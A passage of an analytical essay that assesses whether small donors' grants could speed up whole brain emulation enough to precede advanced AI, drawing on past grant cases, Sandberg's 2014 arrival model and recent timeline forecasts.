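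Foresight also funded a comprehensive report on human-scale emulation to attract talent and money to the field. Foresight does not identify the report, but its description closely fits the 2025 report by Zanichelli and colleagues. If they are the same, Foresight funded a successor to FHI's roadmap that has a similar purpose.

Most of the other projects are too recent to judge, and some would have worried the participants in the 2011 workshop. Foresight's call for proposals invites neuromorphic systems that imitate functions such as empathy, and AI models trained to match brain activity. Its aim has also shifted, and by 2026 it wanted emulation research to improve humanity's "defensive position as AI advances", according to the grants directory Granted AI. This goal is broader than making emulation arrive first, and a grantee could serve it by improving AI.

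Other recent philanthropy has mainly funded brain mapping, through E11 Bio and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which runs Janelia. The institute has an endowment in the tens of billions of dollars, so its spending is weak evidence of what small funders can do.

### A plan, a brain, a model and a dataset

| Case | Money | What it bought | What would probably have happened otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
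| FHI roadmap | perhaps £35,000 | a plan | a similar survey some years later |
| Brain Preservation Prize | about $137,000 in listed donations by 2018 | two preserved brains and a new method | a rival preserves a small brain; the pig brain takes much longer |
| OpenWorm | about $120,000 in crowdfunding, plus volunteers' time | a model without the necessary data | slower work on the same model |
| Nemaload | about $110,000 of $1 million | part of an instrument, and no complete dataset | much the same |
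| Foresight grants | perhaps $500,000 a year for neurotechnology | a report and early research | unclear; some projects had few other funders |

The preservation prize succeeded because the problem suited a prize. Judges could check a solution by looking at slices of brain, the main idea was decades old, and one capable person needed less than a year to make it work. An entrant should be willing to spend up to the value of the prize multiplied by the probability of winning it, so nine months of work was a reasonable gamble for a good chance at $106,000.

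A donor could offer a prize for the worm too, since the test with two groups of trained worms has a clear result. But if an attempt costs $1 million and has a one-in-four chance of success, the prize would have to be at least $4 million to attract anyone motivated by money. A direct grant would cost the donor less, but the donor would lose the money if the attempt failed.

Of the things small donors have bought or tried to buy, a dataset could most plausibly affect the date of emulation. OpenWorm's software could do little without measurements, and those measurements would have been useful whichever group wrote the software. The roadmap cost the least, but it could only identify which data to collect. The work on preserving brains produced results that scanning laboratories did not need.

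### Successes, motives and missing comparisons

These five cases are a biased sample of small grants. People remember the Brain Preservation Prize because somebody won it, and they know about Nemaload largely because Dalrymple discussed it on a popular forum. A Japanese group proposed a "Perfect C. elegans" project in 1998 and seems to have abandoned it, and other attempts probably left no trace. Even in a random sample of five, one clear success would be consistent with a long-run success rate anywhere from about 1% to 70%.

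Many of the accounts also come from people with something at stake. The foundation reported on its own prize, and Song went on to found Nectome, which is developing the winning method. Dalrymple had an understandable reason to attribute his project's end partly to money, though he was also frank about his own mistakes.

The donors had different aims, so their grants can't all be judged by one standard. When a reader of the 2021 review suggested that the lack of progress on worms might be good, another replied that he wanted emulation because he wanted to avoid death. Hanson's $5,000 served the aim of avoiding death well. A safety-motivated funder who gave the same amount hoping that emulation would arrive before de novo AI would have achieved almost nothing toward that goal.

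Nobody randomly chose which of several similar emulation projects to fund. Mikula's entry is the closest comparison, because it shows roughly how far another scientist had got without inventing Song's method. But Mikula was also competing for the prize, so his progress doesn't show what would have happened if Wilf had never offered the money.

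## How far money could move the date, and whether that would matter

We can't observe what would have happened without a particular grant, but a model of emulation's arrival can show how much the date depends on each input. In the main version of Sandberg's 2014 model, a year gained on neuroscience brings emulation forward by about four months on average, and a year gained on scanning by about one month. Whether a few months matter depends on how close together emulation and advanced AI would arrive, and most current forecasts don't put them close together.

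### How the model draws a date

Sandberg's program generated 100,000 imaginary futures. In each one it drew a date for computing, a date for scanning and a date for neuroscience, and took the latest of the three.

To estimate when computing will be ready, the program first draws the level of detail an emulation needs at random, since nobody knows it, from a distribution centred on a detailed model of each cell's electrical behaviour. This level determines how many neurons, synapses or molecules the computer has to update, and so how much computing power it needs. The program then picks a budget between $1 million and $1 billion, with each tenfold range equally likely. To predict prices, Sandberg fitted S-shaped curves to historical data, so computing power per dollar grows quickly at first and later levels off. Computing is ready in the first year when the budget buys enough power to run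 one emulation in real time. A project could start earlier if it ran its emulation more slowly, but the model leaves this out.

Sandberg's model counts the dates for scanning and neuroscience from the same starting point, which it picks at random from the 30 years after 2014. This starting point is when researchers move from small exploratory scans to an industrial effort to scan whole brains. Scanning then takes a number of years drawn from a bell curve centred on 10 with a standard deviation of 10, and the program turns any negative draw into a positive one. For neuroscience, Sandberg used a wider curve, with a standard deviation of 30 years, because success depends on funding, luck and whether researchers happen to choose methods that suit the brain.

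Suppose serious research starts in 2028, scanning takes 12 years, neuroscience takes 24, and computing becomes affordable in 2058. Scanning would be ready in 2040 and neuroscience in 2052, but emulation would have to wait for affordable computing until 2058. A donor who shortened the neuroscience by five years would not change that date.

### Results and how much they depend on the computing data

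Sandberg ran the model with two sets of historical computing data, and then again with a curve that never levels off.

| Version | Median arrival | Middle half of arrivals | Computing last | Scanning last | Neuroscience last | Computing never good enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main data | 2064 | 2053 to 2080 | 56% | 8% | 35% | 20% |
| Alternative data | 2059 | 2047 to 2074 | 32% | 17% | 51% | 51% |
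| No levelling off | 2115 | 2101 to 2129 | nearly always | rarely | rarely | none |

All the dates assume that emulation arrives. The percentages showing which input arrives last must also exclude futures without emulation, because with the alternative data, computing is never good enough in 51% of futures but arrives last in only 32%.

The version with no levelling off has the latest median, even though its curve has no ceiling. It follows the slow long-term trend in computing and misses the faster growth after 2000, so it takes much longer to reach the required power. Sandberg wrote that the alternative versions did not change his conclusions drastically. That is fair for his broad conclusion that emulation could go from negligible to important within a few decades. But the choice of version matters to a donor, because money spent on neuroscience has a reasonable chance of changing the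 date in the first two versions and almost none in the third.

He also warned that the results mostly combine "the author's own guesses" about each input. The widths of the scanning and neuroscience curves are not based on data, and he doubted that anyone could do better for neuroscience, because researchers won't know what kind of problem they face until they have made progress on it. The model is more useful for showing how the inputs interact than for predicting a year.

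### What a year gained on one input is worth

If a grant makes one input ready d years sooner, emulation arrives d years sooner when that input would have been last by more than d years. When the input would have been last by less than that, emulation gains only the difference, because another input then becomes the last. When the input would not have been last, emulation gains nothing. For a small d, the middle case is rare, so

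expected gain ≈ d × (probability that this input is last).

With the main data, gaining a year on scanning brings the date of brain emulation forward by 0.08 years (one month), and gaining a year on neuroscience brings it forward by 0.35 years (just over four months). Starting serious research a year sooner gains a year on both, which brings the date forward by 0.43 years (five months). With the alternative data, the same three gains bring it forward by 0.17, 0.51 and 0.68 years.

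The alternative data look much better for donors, but they also include many more futures in which emulation never arrives. Counting those futures as zero gain, an earlier start brings emulation forward by an average of 0.43 × 0.80 = 0.34 years with the main data and 0.68 × 0.49 = 0.33 years with the alternative. The two versions differ on nearly everything else, so this agreement is reassuring, though it may be a coincidence.

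The approximation overstates the effect of large gains. If neuroscience would be ready in 2055 and computing in 2052, saving one year on neuroscience brings emulation forward by a year, but saving ten years brings it forward by only three, because computing still wouldn't be ready until 2052. A donor with a lot of money would eventually have to fund progress on more than one input.

The model may also undervalue faster scanning. Sandberg suggested that better scanning would probably speed up neuroscience, but he left this effect out of the model. If getting scanning a year earlier also brought the neuroscience forward by six months, the expected gain would be 0.08 + 0.5 × 0.35, or about 0.26 years. That is about three times the gain from scanning alone, and is probably the best argument for funding connectomics even if scanning is unlikely to be the last technology ready.

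None of this gives the cost of bringing the date forward by a year, and the model does not link research spending to progress. For a rough estimate, suppose the neuroscience of emulation requires a fixed total amount of money and the field spends $20 million a year. A $2 million grant then saves a tenth of a year, or 36 days. Multiplying by 0.35 gives an expected gain of 13 days. But the grant removes the last $2 million of work, so the gain depends on how fast the field is spending when it finishes. If the field has grown to $200 million a year by then, the expected gain is a little over one day. Early grants would do much better than this only if they helped the field grow or solved a problem that money alone would not have solved later.

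### Futures in which emulation arrives early

A safety-motivated funder needs to look mainly at the futures where emulation arrives fairly early, since only in those can it come before de novo AI, rather than at an average over all futures. In Sandberg's results, emulation tends to arrive earlier when scanning or neuroscience is the last requirement to be met than when computing is. One reason is that he assumed serious research would begin within 30 years. Another is that in some futures computing power only just reaches the required level, and does so very late.

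He did not report how often each input is last among the early futures. If scanning or neuroscience were last in 80% of them, starting research a year sooner would bring emulation forward by an average of 0.8 years in those futures, almost twice the overall average. The higher figure is more relevant to a donor who cares only about beating AI, but such futures are rare. Only 2.4% of arrivals come before 2040 with the main data, and 10% with the alternative.

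In some futures, brain emulation arrives early because a project was unusually fast or well funded. A small donor would probably add less in those futures, since somebody else is already paying for the work.

### The input most likely to be last now

Computing was the input most likely to limit brain emulation in 2014, and it now looks the least likely. Schons estimates that simulating a human brain with the simplest possible neurons would require about 20,000 graphics processors. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* assumes more detailed neurons that can also learn, and estimates 10,000 to 40,000 processors after allowing for more efficient software. At the post's upper price of $80,000 an hour, running the simulation continuously for a year would cost about $700 million, which is within the range of budgets Sandberg considered.

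A team at Fudan University in China has run a model with 86 billion neurons on 14,000 processors, though at 1/120th of real speed. According to Schons, the team had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, and gave each neuron only a tenth to a fifth as many synapses as a real one has. The computer was nearly large enough, but nobody had the data needed for an accurate model.

Computing could still be the last technology to be ready if an emulation has to track individual molecules. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists for *What are memories made of?* and found no consensus on how much detail someone would need to read a memory from a brain. Most thought it would require measuring the types and locations of at least some individual biomolecules. Measuring a molecule does not always mean simulating it, but if emulation requires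 simulating all of a brain's proteins, Sandberg's model suggests that computers will probably never be powerful enough.

Scanning a human brain would be an enormous job, but mainly an industrial one. The LessWrong post estimates that it would take roughly 190,000 microscope-years with electron microscopes, or 16,000 with swollen tissue and faster light microscopes. Finishing in a year with light microscopes would take about 16,000 of them, along with 1,000 to 2,000 people to prepare the tissue. The post compares the total workforce, including the people who build the microscopes, to that of a single large factory.

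Neuroscience has no comparable plan. The equations for how a neuron responds within milliseconds are decades old, but researchers lack the rules by which neurons and synapses change over hours and days. An emulation needs those rules to learn or remember. High-resolution imaging destroys the tissue, so nobody can image the same synapse in detail twice. The post proposes growing neurons in dishes, stimulating them, and examining a different one at each stage. A million such measurements would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Its author doesn't know which number of measurements is closer to what emulation needs.

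Recordings from living brains are improving, but too slowly to settle the matter soon. According to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, researchers can now record tens of thousands to millions of neurons at once in small animals, about 100 times more than 25 years ago. Starting from a million neurons and continuing at that rate, they would reach all 70 million in a mouse in about 23 years and all 86 billion in a human in about 62 years. Even these estimates may be optimistic, because light does not travel far through brain tissue.

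So neuroscience is probably the limiting input now. If it had a 75% chance of being the last input ready, a donor who sped it up by a year would bring emulation forward by an expected nine months, more than twice the 2014 figure. But neuroscience is also the hardest input to speed up with money and the most likely to help neuromorphic AI.

### The objection that emulation will come too late

In the 2010 debate on LessWrong, one participant argued that money spent on emulation would be wasted, because emulation would come long after engineered AI however much anyone spent. He said that engineers almost always beat people who try to copy nature in full. His examples were the first aeroplane, which nobody built by scanning a bird, and the AI systems that existed then, none of which came from scanning a brain.

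Another participant replied that the technology that is easier to build won't necessarily come first if nobody knows what to build. Emulation might not require understanding intelligence, and the need for that understanding could have held engineered AI back for a very long time. He was also asked whether he was more than 90% confident, given that informed people such as Hanson disagreed, and he said he was. Without very high confidence, the value of an extra dollar would still be an open question.

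His prediction looks much better now than it did then, because developers have built very capable AI without copying a brain or first working out a detailed theory of intelligence. The need for such a theory was supposed to slow them down enough for emulation to catch up.

### Forecasts that measure different things

Most forecasts for emulation and AI can't simply be subtracted from each other. The strictest definition of emulation comes from the survey of neuroscientists that Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues ran between August and October 2024. They asked when somebody would have made a digital brain whose behaviour was indistinguishable from the original's. The median respondent gave a 10% chance for humans by 2075, 50% by 2125 and 90% by 2200. The 50% date was 2065 for a mouse and 2045 for the worm *C. elegans*.

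These dates are less precise than they look because respondents chose from a fixed list with no options between 2095 and 2125, so the median could not fall between those years. Only 12% of the invited memory specialists and 7% of the other invited neuroscientists took part. However, the invitation did not mention emulation, so enthusiasts had no special reason to respond.

Schons thinks the first human emulation could arrive much earlier, by the late 2040s, but he calls this optimistic and says it could take 20 to 50 years longer. His date is also for a generic brain, not a copy of a particular person. *Research Report* (2025), the overview of the larger report he led, sets an even lower bar for what counts as an emulation. A minimal emulation has to cover nearly all the neurons, follow an accurate wiring diagram and model different cell types at the speed of individual spikes, but it doesn't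 have to learn.

The earliest AI forecast concerns programming. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company has an Automated Coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In an August update, the project said its timelines had shortened slightly further.

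*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* forecasts that AGI will arrive within 20 years, and probably within five to ten.

| Forecast | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Sandberg, 2014 | one human emulation running in real time, if it ever arrives | median 2064 |
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, survey of 2024 | human emulation that behaves indistinguishably from the original | median 2125 |
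| Schons, 2026 | first generic human emulation | late 2040s, possibly 20 to 50 years later |
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | AI company prefers its AI coders to all its human ones | mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, 2026 | AGI | within 20 years, probably five to ten |

The race looks close in this table only if we compare the most favourable forecast for emulation, Schons's, with the latest date for AGI, since Schons's date falls at about the end of those 20 years. An automated coder is a weaker milestone than AGI, so we can't tell from its date when the race would end, but an automated coder would probably speed up the remaining AI research.

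### How a few months change the chance of coming first

Let L be the average number of years by which forecasters expect AI to beat emulation, and σ the standard deviation of that lead. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, the chance that emulation comes first is Φ(−L/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Bringing emulation forward by δ years raises that chance by roughly

δ × φ(L/σ) / σ,

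where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. In words, a small shift matters only as often as the two technologies would have arrived within that short time of each other.

The table is an invented example with σ set at 15 years. In Sandberg's main version, an extra year of serious research moves the date by five months.

| Expected lead of AI | Chance that emulation comes first | Added by one month | Added by five months |
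|---|---|---|---|
| none | 50% | 0.22 points | 1.1 points |
| 15 years | 16% | 0.13 points | 0.68 points |
| 30 years | 2.3% | 0.03 points | 0.15 points |
| 45 years | 0.13% | 0.0025 points | 0.013 points |

The first row applies if Schons's optimistic date is right and AGI takes the full 20 years. If AGI arrives within five to ten years, it will precede Sandberg's median date for emulation by about 30 years. With a 30-year lead, five months adds 0.15 percentage points to the chance of emulation coming first. If emulation coming first would raise the chance of a good outcome from 20% to 60%, the overall chance of a good outcome rises by 0.06 points. That could still be worth a fair amount of money if human survival is at stake, but a year of faster research for the whole field would cost far more than a small donor has. A grant that gained 13 days would add about 0.013 points to the chance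 of emulation coming first.

These results depend heavily on σ. If it were 10 years, emulation's chance of arriving first despite a 30-year AI lead would fall from 2.3% to 0.13%, and small shifts in emulation's date would change that chance less. The two dates are also linked, because AI could speed up emulation research and brain research could speed up AI. The futures with early emulation may therefore also be the ones with early AI, which would make it harder for emulation to overtake AI.

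The too-late objection therefore holds at almost any level of funding if you accept the neuroscientists' median and expect AGI in the 2030s, but it's much weaker if you accept Schons's date and don't expect AGI until the late 2040s.

### Faster connectomics

Supporters of emulation can reply that the forecasts underestimate how much AI will help. Software already does much of the work of checking traced neurons, and better AI might design experiments, fit models to data and control microscopes. David Dalrymple, who had tried to emulate the worm, presented a plan for a fast uploading project at a Foresight workshop. The organiser of *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a later discussion with Sandberg and others, thought the plan would be "huge if true".

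Schons expects extraordinary acceleration in some steps, but doubts that a process with dozens of interdependent steps will speed up as much overall. AI does not shorten the time that chemical reactions need. Suppose an emulation project needs 12 years of computer work followed by eight years in the laboratory. If AI does the computer work ten times faster, the total falls from 20 years to 9.2. Making the AI infinitely fast would save only another 1.2 years.

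The LessWrong post applies this reasoning to a world that already has AGI. Working out how neurons change would take three to 12 months, because cultured neurons need one to three months to mature. Testing the method on a mouse would take two to four months, and scanning a human brain another two to four. Its author thinks six months is possible if everything works the first time and somebody spends around $10 billion, but that more than a year is more likely. On this view, AGI still comes before emulation but greatly shortens the wait for it.

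It also makes early grants less valuable, because AI would redo most of the work more quickly. The post estimates how many months early grants would still cut from the wait after AGI arrives, and credits a share of those months to a donor of $100 million.

| AGI arrives in | Emulation spending before then | Months saved by the whole field | Donor's share | Months saved by the donor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
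| 3 years | $100 million | 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 5 years | $250 million | 1 | 30% | 0.3 |
| 10 years | $600 million | 2 | 15% | 0.3 |
| 20 years | $3 billion | 3 | 3% | 0.1 |

The donor's result hardly changes with the date of AGI, because a longer wait lets the field achieve more but makes $100 million a smaller share of its funding. The weak point is the third column, whose figures the author appears to have chosen by judgement. If ten years of work saved 12 months instead of two, the donor's share would be 1.8 months. This might happen if researchers finished a slow physical task in advance, such as mapping a mouse connectome. But the author points out that a connectome made before anyone understands how neurons learn might lack the right molecular information, and researchers would then have to scan another mouse.

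### A slower race

Governments or companies might also agree to slow AI down. A slowdown of 15 years would move the donor in the worked example from the 30-year row to the 15-year row, where each month is worth more than four times as much. The slowdown could have any purpose, but it would have to exempt emulation research. If it restricted the AI tools used in connectomics, emulation would lose some of the time it gained.

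A slowdown might break down before emulation was ready. The LessWrong post models this with a pause that has a constant chance h of collapsing each month. If emulation needs T months and a grant shortens this by Δ months, the grant matters only when the pause lasts long enough for the shorter schedule but not the longer one. The probability of that is

V ≈ Δ × h × e^(−hT).

The grant is unnecessary if the pause is very stable, and it doesn't help if the pause is so fragile that it collapses before emulation is ready even with the grant. V is largest when the pause lasts T months on average. If T is 12 months after AGI and Δ is 0.3 months, V is at most 0.9%. It falls to 0.4% if the pause lasts five years on average, and to 0.2% if it lasts three months.

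The author then assumes a 10% chance that emulations are useful for safety at all and, if they are, a 10% chance that politics would allow a pause. If having emulations in time lowered the risk of catastrophe by ten points, and V were a typical 0.3%, then $100 million would reduce the overall risk by about 0.0003 points. Assuming a 50% chance of a pause would make the reduction five times as large, but it would still be small because 0.3 months is so short.

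Donors could move the date further if a pause began before AGI, because AI would not be about to redo all the work. Suppose emulation would take 15 years under such a pause and a donor could bring it forward by five months. If the pause lasted 15 years on average, V would be 1%, slightly more than in the best case after AGI. But countries would have to maintain the agreement for far longer than a year, and during that time other people's brain research might make neuromorphic AI easier to build.

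### How useful early emulations would be

Salamon's case for emulation relied partly on emulations running a thousand times faster than people. The LessWrong post estimates that the first emulations could run at no more than about five times human speed, because thousands of processors have to exchange signals after simulating each tenth of a millisecond of brain activity. At that speed, a four-year lead would give each emulation 20 subjective years to prepare for AI, instead of 4,000.

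The emulations would also be expensive. The post's central estimate is $40,000 for an hour of computing, so each hour of an emulated person's work would cost between $8,000 and $40,000, compared with about $200 for a senior professional. AI systems would do most kinds of work far more cheaply than emulations. All the AI chips in the world at the end of 2025 could have run around 900 emulations, which is enough for a large research institute but not for the emulated civilisation Hanson imagined.

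Waiting would make emulations cheaper. In Sandberg's model, if computing is the last input, a million dollars buys at most one emulation when the technology arrives. If neuroscience is last, computers may have improved for decades by then, and a million dollars could sometimes buy millions or even billions of emulations. A donor who speeds up neuroscience therefore gets emulations sooner but fewer of them at first. Hanson would have welcomed the slower start, because people would have longer to adjust. But if the donor wanted emulated researchers to work out how to control AI before anyone built it, much of the time the grant had gained would pass before emulations became cheap.
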